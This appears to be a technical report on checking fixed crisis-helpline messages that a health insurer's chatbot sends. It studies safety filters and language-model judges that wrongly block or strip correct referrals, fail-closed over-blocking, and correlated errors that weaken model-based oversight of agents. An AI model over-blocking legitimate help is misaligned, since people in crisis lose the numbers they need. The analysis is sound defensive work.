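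The researchers applied the rules in two ways. In the first, a language model judged each conversation directly against the rules. In the second, the same model answered sixteen factual questions about each conversation, and code replaced one answer by searching the reply for 988 or 911. Fixed logic then turned the sixteen answers into a verdict.

In 65 of the 294 conversations, the chatbot's reply already contained 988 or 911. The judge still marked 55 of those 65 replies (84.6%) as needing a crisis resource. When the researchers prompted the same model to check whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it detected one in 54. Letting the judge explain its reasoning reduced these errors only from 55 to 54. The text search cannot make this mistake, because it only looks for the digits.

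This judge might well block the message for the member in Ohio for lacking a number, even though it contains both. But the 84.6% result comes from one prompt and one older open model, a compressed version of Llama 3.3, and the replies were written by chatbots, not stored as templates. It therefore doesn't estimate how a current model would perform, though it is a good reason to ask a judge a narrow factual question instead of whether a message satisfies a policy.

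The text search was better only at that one task. The rule-based system raised a false alarm on 48.1% of the 81 messages that, according to clinicians' labels, did not break the crisis-resource rule, while the judge did so on 28.4%. The text search would also fail outside the United States, because its list contains only American resources. It would not recognize 999 as a crisis number in a correct message to the member in Leeds.

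#### Blocking when in doubt

Lyu and colleagues' system was "fail-closed", meaning it chose the more cautious answer when uncertain. It treated a possible sign of crisis as real and a possible helpline as missing. The researchers tested this policy on 500 borderline health prompts that other safety models had mostly judged harmless. After they revised the rules and the factual questions, the system replaced 16% of replies, up from 6%.

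Most of the replacements came from 56 conversations in which the model's answers were not in the required format and left a question about acute distress undecided. The system treated all 56 as crises. If it had ignored undecided facts, it would have replaced only 24 of the 500 replies. The clinicians saw that the policy caused these extra replacements and chose to keep it, but the researchers concluded that the system was not ready for users. The researchers did not evaluate the replacement messages, which were placeholders that the clinicians had not yet reviewed.

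If a check blocks a chatbot's answer when in doubt, someone may be given a helpline they don't need. If the insurer applied the same policy to its crisis referral, the check would remove a helpline whenever the result was uncertain. So an operator should not reuse the "block when in doubt" setting for the model's answers on its safety messages.

#### Other evidence on false alarms

*Beyond Simulations* (2026), which covers real conversations with a mental health chatbot, reports that a language model judged each session four times. In September, one flag out of four was enough to send a session to a clinician. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could sustainably review, so from December the rule required three flags.

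Requiring several flags works well against random errors. If each of four runs wrongly flagged 5% of sessions independently, 18.5% of sessions would get at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.95⁴), but only about 0.05% would get three or more. Requiring several flags does much less against an error that the judge makes every time. Lyu and colleagues' judge gave identical verdicts in three runs with the randomness turned off. With some randomness, its final outcome changed in only 30 of the 294 conversations, so a vote would probably have repeated most of its mistakes about 988 and 911.

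Other studies measure false alarms on what users write. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a crisis filter from the health technology company Verily raised seven false alarms in 1,800 messages, or 0.8% of those without a crisis. That rate is very good for deciding when to send a referral, but it doesn't show how the filter would treat the referral itself, which mentions suicide while offering help.

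The safety classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) flagged prompts that began with a typical attempt to override a model's instructions, even when the actual request was harmless. A classifier that reacts to wording in this way might also flag a crisis message that contains "overdose" or "suicide", though the study didn't test that. Some of the classifier's apparent false alarms were debatable because the benchmark had labelled questionable prompts as safe, but a correct, approved referral would be easier to label.

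Even a published average would be of limited use to the insurer, because its stored messages don't vary. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block a given message either every time or never. If it wrongly blocked 1% of the insurer's 360 messages, three or four would never reach anyone, and one of them might be the overdose message for Spanish speakers in the United States. The insurer can find out how many of its messages would be blocked by running the classifier on all 360.

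Checks also add delay, but usually not much. In NVIDIA's two examples, the model-based output check took 0.40 and 0.46 seconds, about a quarter of the total time for model calls. Someone reading a chat would hardly notice, though a caller might hear a short pause. Comparing a message with a list of approved numbers takes almost no time.

### What a suppressed referral can cost in law

Some operators have a legal duty to send the message that a later check might remove. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), puts this duty on operators of companion chatbots. It also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

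From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued. If the software counts a referral as soon as the earlier check triggers it, and a later check removes the message, the operator will report a referral that nobody received.

It is less clear whether one suppressed message would break the law. The statute requires operators to maintain a protocol, and an operator could argue that a single failure doesn't mean it had none. That argument would be much weaker if a filter removed the helpline from every referral for months.

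New York law links the referral more closely to detection. According to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion's protocol must include reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and, "upon detection", a notification that refers the user to a crisis service. A log that shows a detection but no notification could therefore be damaging evidence. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 per day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

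The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Nebraska's law takes effect on July 1, 2027. Oregon's law will also allow private lawsuits, with damages of $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). All the state laws in MultiState's count require a crisis protocol, and those in Georgia and Washington extend it to self-harm related to eating disorders.

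According to Mayer Brown's (2026) summary, Washington's law requires operators to refer users to "appropriate crisis resources" and to take reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. An operator that installs a strict output filter to prevent such content might also block the referrals it is required to make.

The health insurer may fall outside California's law, and EACCNY, a New York chamber of commerce, describes a similar exemption for customer service systems in New York. But an exemption would not protect the insurer from other claims, such as negligence, if its software removed a helpline from a message to someone in crisis.

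### Do these cases count against every later check?

The faults above come from checks designed for other kinds of text, or from software that removes a message as soon as a check flags it. Operators could avoid most of the damage by using a different check or by responding differently when a message is flagged, so these faults don't show that replacement messages should skip every later check.

A check could compare the telephone numbers in the finished message with the approved numbers for the member's location. It would pass the correct message for the member in Ohio because it ignores words such as "overdose" and "suicide". If it ran last, it would also catch damage from the other checks, such as the `{PHONE}` tag in place of Lifeline's number or the message about a pharmacist that contains no number. It could raise false alarms if its list were incomplete or if it treated "13 11 14"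 and "131114" as different numbers. The insurer can find both faults before release because the list and the messages are its own.

What the software does after a failed check matters just as much. A judge that is wrong about 55 of 65 messages is a nuisance if the software only logs its verdicts, but dangerous if the software deletes a helpline number from the message. Bedrock's detect mode lets an operator review false alarms without affecting customers, and by default, Guardrails AI only logs failures.

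NeMo Guardrails needs more care. NVIDIA's *Generation Options* explains how to run a prepared message through the toolkit's output checks, which can leave it unchanged, alter it, or replace it with the standard refusal. If the insurer forwarded whatever came back, the member might not receive the helpline details. The insurer could instead keep the approved message, request the log of which checks were triggered, and have someone investigate why they changed or blocked it.

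Skipping every check would prevent a filter from masking the number for the member in Perth. But if the software chose the American row of the table for the member in Leeds, nothing would stop it from sending her 988.

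## Which checks are worth running, and what should be sent when one fails?

A short calculation can weigh the faults a check would catch against the correct messages it would reject. The result depends on how often the check is right and on what the software sends when it rejects a message.

### When does a check do more good than harm?

The calculation needs five quantities:

- q is the share of replacement messages that are faulty.
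- d is the share of those faults that the check catches.
- f is the false alarm rate, the share of correct messages that the check rejects.
- B is the loss when a member receives a faulty message.
- F is the loss when she receives whatever the software sends instead.

The losses are on a scale where a correct message costs nothing. Without a check, the average loss per message is q·B. With a check, a member can lose out in three ways. The check may miss a fault, which costs B. It may catch a fault, in which case she gets the substitute, which costs F. Or it may reject a correct message, which also costs F. The average loss is then:

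> q·(1 − d)·B + q·d·F + (1 − q)·f·F

Ignoring the cost of running it, the check pays when this is less than q·B, which simplifies to:

> q·d·(B − F) > (1 − q)·f·F

The left side is the benefit of catching faults and the right side is the harm from false alarms. If the substitute is as bad as the faulty message, the left side is zero and even a perfect check is useless.

The two illustrative cases below use assumed numbers. In both, 0.5% of messages are faulty, and each faulty message causes 100 units of harm.

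| | General classifier, with a bare refusal as substitute | Rule-based check, with a good last-resort message |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught (d) | 10% | 90% |
| False alarm rate (f) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Loss from the substitute (F) | 60 | 5 |
| Benefit per message | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Harm per message | 2.99 | 0.0005 |
| Faults caught in 100,000 messages | 50 | 450 |
| Correct messages rejected in 100,000 | 4,975 | about 10 |

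With no check, the average loss is 0.5 per message. The classifier raises it to about 3.5, and the rule-based check lowers it to about 0.07.

The classifier's main problem is its false alarm rate, rather than its low catch rate, because 199 of every 200 messages it checks are correct. Even if it caught every fault, the benefit would rise to only 0.2, still far below the harm of 2.99. If rejected messages are replaced with a bare refusal, this classifier is worth running only if it rejects fewer than one in about 3,000 correct messages.

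The substitute message matters almost as much. If the insurer kept the same classifier but sent the good last-resort message, the harm would fall by over 90%, from 2.99 to 0.25, though the classifier still wouldn't be worth running.

Even a fairly noisy check can be worthwhile if the message sent after a rejection is almost as good as the original. Suppose a language model writes a one-sentence acknowledgement above the stored referral, and a second model judges that sentence. If the judge rejects it, the software sends the referral alone, which does the member very little harm. Suppose also that 2% of acknowledgements are harmful, and that the judge catches half of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. If a harmful acknowledgement does 20 units of harm and a missing one does 1, catching harmful acknowledgements prevents a net 0.19 units of harm per message, while rejecting good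 ones causes about 0.05. So an operator could reasonably use a model to check the optional part of a message, even if it should never let the same model remove the telephone numbers.

#### The same rule for a single alarm

The inequality can also be written as a test for when to replace a message:

> Pr(the message is faulty | the check rejected it) > F / B

In the first case, about 1% of the classifier's alarms are real (50 of 5,025), but the insurer should replace a message with a bare refusal only if the chance of a fault is above 60%. In the second case, about 98% of alarms are real and the threshold is 5%. This version of the rule is easier to use because staff can read a sample of rejected messages and count how many were faulty, without estimating q, d and f separately.

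If a check crashes or takes too long for reasons unrelated to the message, the software should send the original, because the chance of a fault is still 0.5%, well below the 5% threshold. This is the opposite of the usual advice to block when in doubt. The exception is when the message itself caused the crash, for instance because a field was empty, since a fault is then much more likely.

### What the averages hide

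B assigns the same value to very different faults. A member who got the Lifeline's old ten-digit number would still reach the right service, so the harm might be 2. Replacing that message with the last-resort message would raise the harm to 5, so the software should send the outdated message and tell staff to correct the number. If a member in Leeds has taken an overdose and is told to call 000, the harm may be far more than 100. The insurer therefore needs to choose a response for each kind of fault.

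The catch rate has a similar problem, because a check that catches 90% of faults may miss the worst ones. If it only compares telephone numbers, it will pass a false promise, sent at two in the morning, that a nurse is about to call.

Faults also tend to come in groups. A rate of 0.5% could mean that one message in 200 is wrong every day, or that every message is wrong for about two days a year because someone made a mistake in the table. In the second case, checking each change to the table would prevent the fault.

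As with the classifier described earlier, a false alarm on fixed text blocks the same message for everyone who should receive it. The insurer can find these false alarms before release by running the check on all 360 messages. Once it has corrected the text or the check, rerunning the check on unchanged text adds nothing.

### What to check before release and what to check at sending

The insurer should check once, before release, everything that stays the same from message to message. This build-time check covers the wording and translations, and confirms that each number belongs to the service named beside it and that the message still makes sense without its optional sentence. The insurer has to repeat it whenever someone changes the text, the table or the code.

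Build-time results are less dependable if the check is a hosted language model, because the provider may change the model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared several automated checks on AI agents' actions. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one check, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field recording which model had replied. An insurer that tested its messages against a hosted model in March might be running a different model in April.

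Run-time checks are for the field values, locale, rendering and delivery, which vary from one message to the next. Ordinary code can do all of the following checks.

| Run-time check | What the code does | A fault it stops | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match to an approved text | Compares the finished message with the stored copy for that category and locale | A masked number, a planted sentence, another filter's refusal | The right text for the wrong country |
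| No unfilled fields | Confirms that every field has a value before filling the template, and looks for leftover braces afterwards | "If you are in danger, call ." | A value that is present but wrong |
| Number registered for the locale | Compares each number with a list for the country where the member is | 988 in a message to Leeds | A wrong guess about where she is |
| Expected language | Compares the message's language label with the language chosen for the conversation | A standard French refusal in place of a Spanish referral | A wrong choice of language |
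| Allowed links | Compares each full address with an approved list | A phishing link, or another company's policy page | An approved page whose content has changed |
| Encoding | Decodes the rendered message and compares the result with the approved text | `O&#x27;Hara` in a text message | An unusual display fault on one phone |

If every field comes from a closed list, the exact match catches most of the problems, because a leftover brace, a planted link or a masked number would each change the text. It has to compare the message with the one that should go out, not with all 360 approved messages. Otherwise it would pass the message about asking a pharmacist even when a different message should go out. The other checks matter more when a template includes a name, or a number from an outside directory. With a name, the software can apply the exact match to the words around it and limit what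 the name may contain.

The check for unfilled fields should look at the values as well as the finished sentence. If the schedule has to return "none" when nobody is working, the software can tell a handoff line that should be blank from a failed lookup. Before offering a call, the software should query the call queue to confirm that it is still accepting requests.

#### Why the check should look at the final message

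On January 9, 2025, Los Angeles County officials sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire. It went to nearly 10 million residents, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025). Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that staff had targeted the alert correctly and that it knew of no obvious sign of trouble on their screens. The software's maker, Genasys, traced the fault to one version of the interface but couldn't reproduce it. The company then added a warning that appears before an alert goes to the whole county.

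The insurer has the same reason to check the message about to leave its systems rather than the settings that produced it. Its code may have chosen the British row correctly and still sent the American one. The checks therefore have to run after every other filter and after the software has fitted the text to the channel. In LangChain, they go first in the middleware list.

A channel's length limit can also cut off part of the message. The message for the member in Ohio has 180 characters. If a channel cut it off at 160, the traditional length of one text message, it would end with "A nurse from our care team". Emergency alerts to American phones are limited to 90 or 360 characters, according to Los Angeles County, which includes a link to a page with more detail. A voice product needs a check that the synthetic voice reads 988 as three digits.

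No check before sending can confirm delivery, but the software can at least wait for the channel to accept the message and try another channel if the first one doesn't.

### Why a second language model may add little

Some operators will also want a language model to check the messages, or two models in case one is wrong. If each model misses 10% of faults, both would miss only 1% of faults if their mistakes were unrelated, but research from 2025 and 2026 shows that models' mistakes are often related.

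Yang tested this directly with 1,119 descriptions of agent actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and four others were language models. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The text patterns missed more on their own, 13.4%, but the patterns and one of those models both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

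To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent checks each combination is worth:

> n = ln(share that all checks miss) / ln(geometric mean of their individual miss rates)

For the two models, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Pairs of models were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, and the patterns paired with one model were worth about 1.9 to 2.1. In these ranges, a request for human review counts as a miss.

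The patterns missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in cloud computing and related infrastructure, an area they weren't written to cover. Yang found no link between the patterns' errors and the models' errors, but couldn't establish statistically that they err independently. The experiment tested agent actions and included no attacker who adapted to the checks. For the insurer, the experiment supports combining different kinds of check, as long as the rules cover every country and language in which the insurer operates.

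Models from different companies still often make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, by asking each to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the paper's formula, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, only slightly better than the 92% average for one model. On a second set of questions, the vote was right 68% of the time, below the 71% average for one model.

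Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice tests were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy.

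Kim and colleagues show that a judge can mark a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same answer. Similarly, a judge that had learned an outdated helpline number would have no basis for flagging it in a rephrased referral.

It is less clear why models share errors. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points to overlapping training data, design choices and evaluation methods. In Yang's data, case difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. The study could not separate several possible causes, including both kinds of judge reading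 instructions literally.

None of these studies tested checks on crisis messages. For the insurer, though, where each check gets its information matters more than the exact cause. A second model that judges a telephone number from memory is a poor check on the first, and it is much better to compare the number with a list that someone has confirmed with the helplines.

That list should be separate from the helpline table that fills the template, because a check against the same table would miss the table's errors. Different people should maintain the list from a different source.

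### What to send when a check fails

When a check rejects a replacement message, the software should send a last-resort message. This is a fixed text without fields that people have approved in advance. For the insurer's crisis messages, it could be:

> I can't help with this here. If you are in danger, call 911 in the US, 999 in the UK or 000 in Australia. To talk to someone, call 988 in the US, 116 123 in the UK or 13 11 14 in Australia. Anywhere else, call your local emergency number.

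This message is worse than a correct one for a single country, because the member has to find her country's number in a list and isn't offered a nurse. But it includes a usable number for each of the insurer's three countries, so she has one even if the software has mistaken her location, and it contains no promise about staff.

The insurer needs a crisis version in each of its five languages. It also needs a plain version for ordinary refusals, such as "I can't help with that request", since someone who asked for stock tips doesn't need a crisis line. If the category is missing, the crisis version is the safer choice because the plain refusal could leave someone in danger without a number to call, though the crisis version would puzzle the person who wanted stock tips.

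The software should make this substitution only once. It should send the last-resort message straight to the channel without running the content checks, because a check that rejected the message would start the kind of loop described earlier. The insurer can safely skip the checks because it ran them on the same unchanging text before release. It should store the message inside the application, not in the helpline table or an outside directory, so that the fault that spoiled the original can't also affect the substitute.

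When a check fails, the member should get the last-resort message immediately, whether or not anyone at the insurer is available. Asking the model for a new version is a poor alternative because it takes time and the new text needs checking again. Holding a doubtful message for human review is no better in a live chat. In Yang's experiment, one model answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those answers count as catches, but 9.8% if nobody is available to review them.

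Staff should also get an alert, because the last-resort message hides the fault from everyone else. The alert should name the template, the country and the check that failed, and include the rejected text. If one wrong row causes 400 failures in an evening, a single alert with a running count is more useful than 400 separate ones.

### Alerts to people other than the user

A message to a friend or a parent needs a different rule. If the insurer sends the member a wrong number, it can correct it in the next message while she is still in the chat, but it can't make her brother forget being told that she may be suicidal. A false alert can frighten him, expose something private and make her less willing to confide in anyone.

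Sending an alert is worthwhile when the expected loss from silence is greater than the expected loss from a false alert. If p is the chance that the user is in serious danger, M the loss from a missed alert and A the loss from a false one, the operator should send it when:

> p·M > (1 − p)·A

If a missed alert is nine times as bad as a false one, the operator should send the alert whenever p is above 10%. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) similarly accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, arguing that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

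This calculation doesn't justify sending an alert to the wrong person, which does harm and helps nobody. So even an operator that accepts many false alarms about danger should be strict about the recipient and the name.

#### Do people review OpenAI's alerts before they go out?

In its May 2026 announcement of Trusted Contact, OpenAI states that "every notification undergoes trained human review before it is sent". Its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also says that an alert can go out only after reviewers have assessed the conversation. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a similar review before alerts to parents about self-harm.

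A review that may take up to an hour would be unacceptable for the message to the user, because the user needs a telephone number at once. The wait is easier to justify for an alert to a friend, because ChatGPT can already have given the user a helpline and encouraged them to contact the friend themselves. The delay can still cause harm if the user is in immediate danger.

The help pages describe the reviewers as assessing the conversation, but don't mention a check of the finished alert, which can have errors of its own. OpenAI's sample alert has a field for the user's name, and the message can go by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app. An operator that copies this design should have code confirm that the recipient accepted the role and hasn't withdrawn, that the address is current, and that the name belongs to the right account. If any check fails, the software should hold the alert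 and pass it to a reviewer. It shouldn't send the contact a last-resort message, because even a vague one would reveal that something was wrong.

The notice to the user also matters because, according to OpenAI, the conversation won't go to a reviewer and the contact won't get an alert unless the user receives the notice. If the software enforces this literally, a filter that wrongly removed the notice would also stop the alert.

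OpenAI's sample alert includes a sentence saying that its systems may have misread the conversation. That wording is sensible for an alert that nobody can withdraw, because it encourages the contact to ask how the person is without assuming the worst.

#### Alerts that come late or not at all

Human review guards against false alerts but does nothing about missed ones. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested parental alerts on more than a dozen new teenage accounts. Testers wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no alert arrived. In separate tests that ran for weeks, they received four alerts, two within an hour, one after three hours and one after three days.

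OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time, but others for longer. The test can't show whether the monitoring failed to flag the conversations or the reviewers decided against an alert. The test also involved parental alerts, and Trusted Contact may perform differently.

Trusted Contact works only for people who have set it up, and OpenAI told a reporter that it wasn't available in voice mode, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). So an operator can't rely on its alerts as a backup when the message to the user is faulty.

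#### Correcting a false alert

Public alerts are hard to take back. When Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile warning in 2018, staff noticed the mistake quickly, but the correction took 38 minutes, according to the FCC, the US communications regulator. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* explains that Hawaii then began requiring two officers to approve every alert and wrote a correction template for future false alerts.

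An operator that alerts friends and relatives should prepare a correction too. It could read:

> At 3:40 p.m. today we sent you a message about Dana by mistake. It concerned a different account.

Staff should send a correction only when the alert named the wrong person or went to the wrong contact. If the user just says they are fine, a correction could persuade the contact not to check on someone who is still in danger.

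Los Angeles County cancelled its mistaken fire warning and sent a second message to explain the error. Over the following days, some phones kept receiving alerts that were no longer active, probably because cell towers sent stored messages when their power returned. The county has since added the date and time to its templates. The two alerts that Common Sense Media received after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens didn't say when the conversation had taken place, so a parent who saw one late couldn't tell whether it was about that evening or the week before.

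## Why do faults in safety paths go unnoticed?

The last-resort message helps only if the code that sends it works, and that code may rarely run. Suppose the insurer sends 1,000 crisis messages a month, 20 of them in Spanish. The rule-based check in the earlier example rejects about 0.46% of messages, so the software would send the Spanish last-resort message roughly once every 11 months. If a developer breaks that code in January, the fault has no effect until a member needs the message, perhaps in December.

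Engineers call a fault latent when it is already in the system but has no symptoms until an unusual event triggers it. Safety paths are prone to latent faults because everyday use doesn't exercise those paths. By contrast, if the assistant gave the wrong opening hours for the insurer's offices, many members would see the mistake and some would complain.

The insurer may not hear about it when a faulty crisis message goes out. There seem to be no published figures on how often people in crisis report a bad message, but reports are probably rare. The member in Ohio has never seen the correct message, so she can't tell if the helpline is missing. If a number doesn't connect, she may try another or give up, but she is unlikely to look for a feedback form. The insurer's log may also look normal, because it shows that the guardrail fired and that the software sent a message.

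### Error handling that nobody had tried

The best statistics on faults of this kind come from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), a study of a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing and processing data across many computers. The researchers read the reports, logs and code, and reproduced 73 of the failures.

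Forty-eight of the 198 failures were catastrophic: all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 44 of those 48 (92%), the software detected a problem that need not have been serious, as its developers had intended, but then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the less severe failures.

The table breaks down the catastrophic failures and adds a made-up equivalent for the insurer.

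| What went wrong | Share of catastrophic failures | How it might look at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | The helpline lookup fails, and the software notes this in a log and sends the message with a gap |
| The code shut everything down over a minor error | 8% | One badly formatted name stops the whole assistant |
| The developer had left a "TODO" or similar note | 2% | A note to add the Spanish text later, where the text should be |
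| The response was so wrong that running it once would have exposed it | 23% | The code looks for the last-resort message in a file that somebody has renamed |
| The error handling had a more complex mistake | 34% | Two lookups fail in an unusual order |
| The cause was something other than error handling | 8% | The assistant runs too slowly for anyone to use |

Simple tests or a careful review of the error handling would have exposed the faults in the first four rows, which add up to 58%. One of the handlers marked "TODO" left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines.

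Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that searches code for the simplest of these mistakes and ran it on nine widely used systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these. The systems' developers were already using other tools to find bugs.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study started from failures, so it left out all the errors that software handled correctly. The 92% therefore doesn't mean that most error handling is broken. The study also depended on somebody noticing and reporting each failure, so a sample like this would miss a wrong helpline number that no user reported.

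### Amazon's case against fallback code

A fallback is a different way of getting the same result when the usual way fails. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses one. Fallback code is hard to test because tests rarely reproduce the conditions in which it will run. It can also fail or make the original problem worse. And because it seldom runs, a mistake in it may surface months or years later, when the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works.

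Gabrielson's main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site around 2001. The site had begun to show delivery times for every product, which each web server kept in a cache, a temporary store of data. As a fallback, a server whose cache failed would query the main database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the whole site and Amazon's warehouses around the world, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the delivery times.

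The insurer's last-resort message is a fallback, so this argument applies to it, though less strongly. The message is fixed text inside the application, so it puts no load on a database and needs no lookup that could fail. Amazon recommends keeping necessary data close at hand for this reason. But the code that swaps in the message still runs rarely, so a mistake there could go unnoticed for as long as the one in Amazon's fallback did.

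Gabrielson also asks why anyone would use the main method if the fallback is more reliable. The insurer does so because its last-resort message is less helpful than a correct message for a single country. An operator that serves one country and has no nurses to offer lacks that reason, so it would probably be better to send the same fixed message every time and have no rarely used template code.

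When a fallback is essential, Amazon runs it in production as often as possible. A service might choose at random between the main result and the fallback result, so that engineers soon notice if either stops working. If the insurer did this, it would deliberately give some members in crisis the worse message, so test accounts would be better.

### Three failures and the checks that might have stopped them

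#### Ariane 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both units shut down after trying to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The standby unit failed first, and the active one failed about 0.05 seconds later.

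The active unit then sent diagnostic information, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart. The insurer's software would make the same kind of mistake if it put another guardrail's refusal in the topic field.

A check on the unit's output could have detected that these were not flight data, but it would not have saved the rocket. The standby unit had already failed for the same reason, so there were no correct data to use instead, and the board concluded that the loss was inevitable by then. In terms of the earlier formula, the substitute was as bad as the faulty message. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead of shutting down. The insurer keeps its last-resort message out of the helpline table so that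 an error in the table can't affect the substitute too.

The fault was in software reused from Ariane 4. It had never caused a failure there because Ariane 4 gained horizontal speed only a fifth as fast as Ariane 5. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path, and the full simulations replaced them with software, partly because the engineers considered the real units already proven.

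#### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a crash can bring down the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, an update crashed its customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the software since February. A template for detecting attacks had 21 input fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values.

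For five months this made no difference. The tests and the first updates had a "wildcard", which accepts anything, in the last field, so the software never needed the missing value. The July update was the first to require a specific value in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed.

CrowdStrike had checked the update before release, but its validator was also built on the assumption that the code would supply 21 values. Intelligent Tech Channels reports that the company released the update because of its earlier tests, its trust in the validator and the success of previous updates. Counting the values actually supplied at the moment of use would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added that check six days later.

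The insurer could easily make this mistake. Its template has five fields. Suppose a developer forgets the handoff line, so the code supplies only four. If every test uses a night-time schedule, when that line is blank anyway, the messages all look right. The first time a nurse is on duty, the software can't find the line it needs, and a member in crisis gets an error. A check that reads only the template's description would miss this fault.

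#### The Los Angeles evacuation alert

Los Angeles County staff correctly targeted their warning about the Kenneth Fire, but it went to nearly 10 million people. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) explains that the outline of the target area never reached the federal alert channel, and that the software didn't warn anyone it was missing. The head of Genasys, which makes the software, said the outline had somehow disappeared and the system had defaulted to the whole county, according to Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says*.

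Genasys blames a network disruption and denies that its software failed, while Garcia's office calls the fault a software failure. Both descriptions may be fair, because even if the network lost the outline, the software sent the alert without it.

A check on the output would very probably have worked here, because it only had to detect that an alert meant for one area had no area attached. Genasys added safeguards of this kind within 48 hours. They warn the sender instead of blocking the alert, which makes sense because a county sometimes needs to reach everyone. The insurer can be stricter, since it never has a good reason to treat a missing country as the United States.

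Clearer wording would also have helped. Garcia's office found the alert vague about which area it covered, so people far from the fire couldn't easily tell that it wasn't for them.

Los Angeles County had used the software for only about three weeks before relying on it, while three other Californian counties had spent about a year on testing and training, according to Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?*. In Monterey, one of the three, the trial revealed a fault that blocked an emergency alert. A longer trial might not have helped Los Angeles, though, because Genasys has never managed to reproduce the missing outline.

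The county cancelled the false alert in under three minutes. People who get a false alert can complain about it, but a missing alert is much harder to notice because the people who should have received it may not know it was due. In the Eaton Fire that same week, neighbourhoods in west Altadena received no evacuation alert until nearly 3:30 a.m., and all 17 people who died in the fire were in that area. Genasys says its technology was working, and it was unclear from early reports whether officials had failed to order the alerts.

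Even a very public failure can be hard to explain. The county first linked the repeated alerts of the following days to cell towers regaining power, but Garcia's report attributed them to overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and alerts that stayed active for too long. The report also suggested that the county's outside reviewers look further into the cause of the original error. According to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, the reviewers left out the false alert, and one official said their review covered only two other fires.

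### A crisis banner that normal test results switched off

A similar fault has turned up in a health chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, with a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Lifeline and should appear when a user describes thoughts of self-harm. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product between January 9 and 11, mainly to see how urgently it told people to seek care. They also recorded when the banner appeared.

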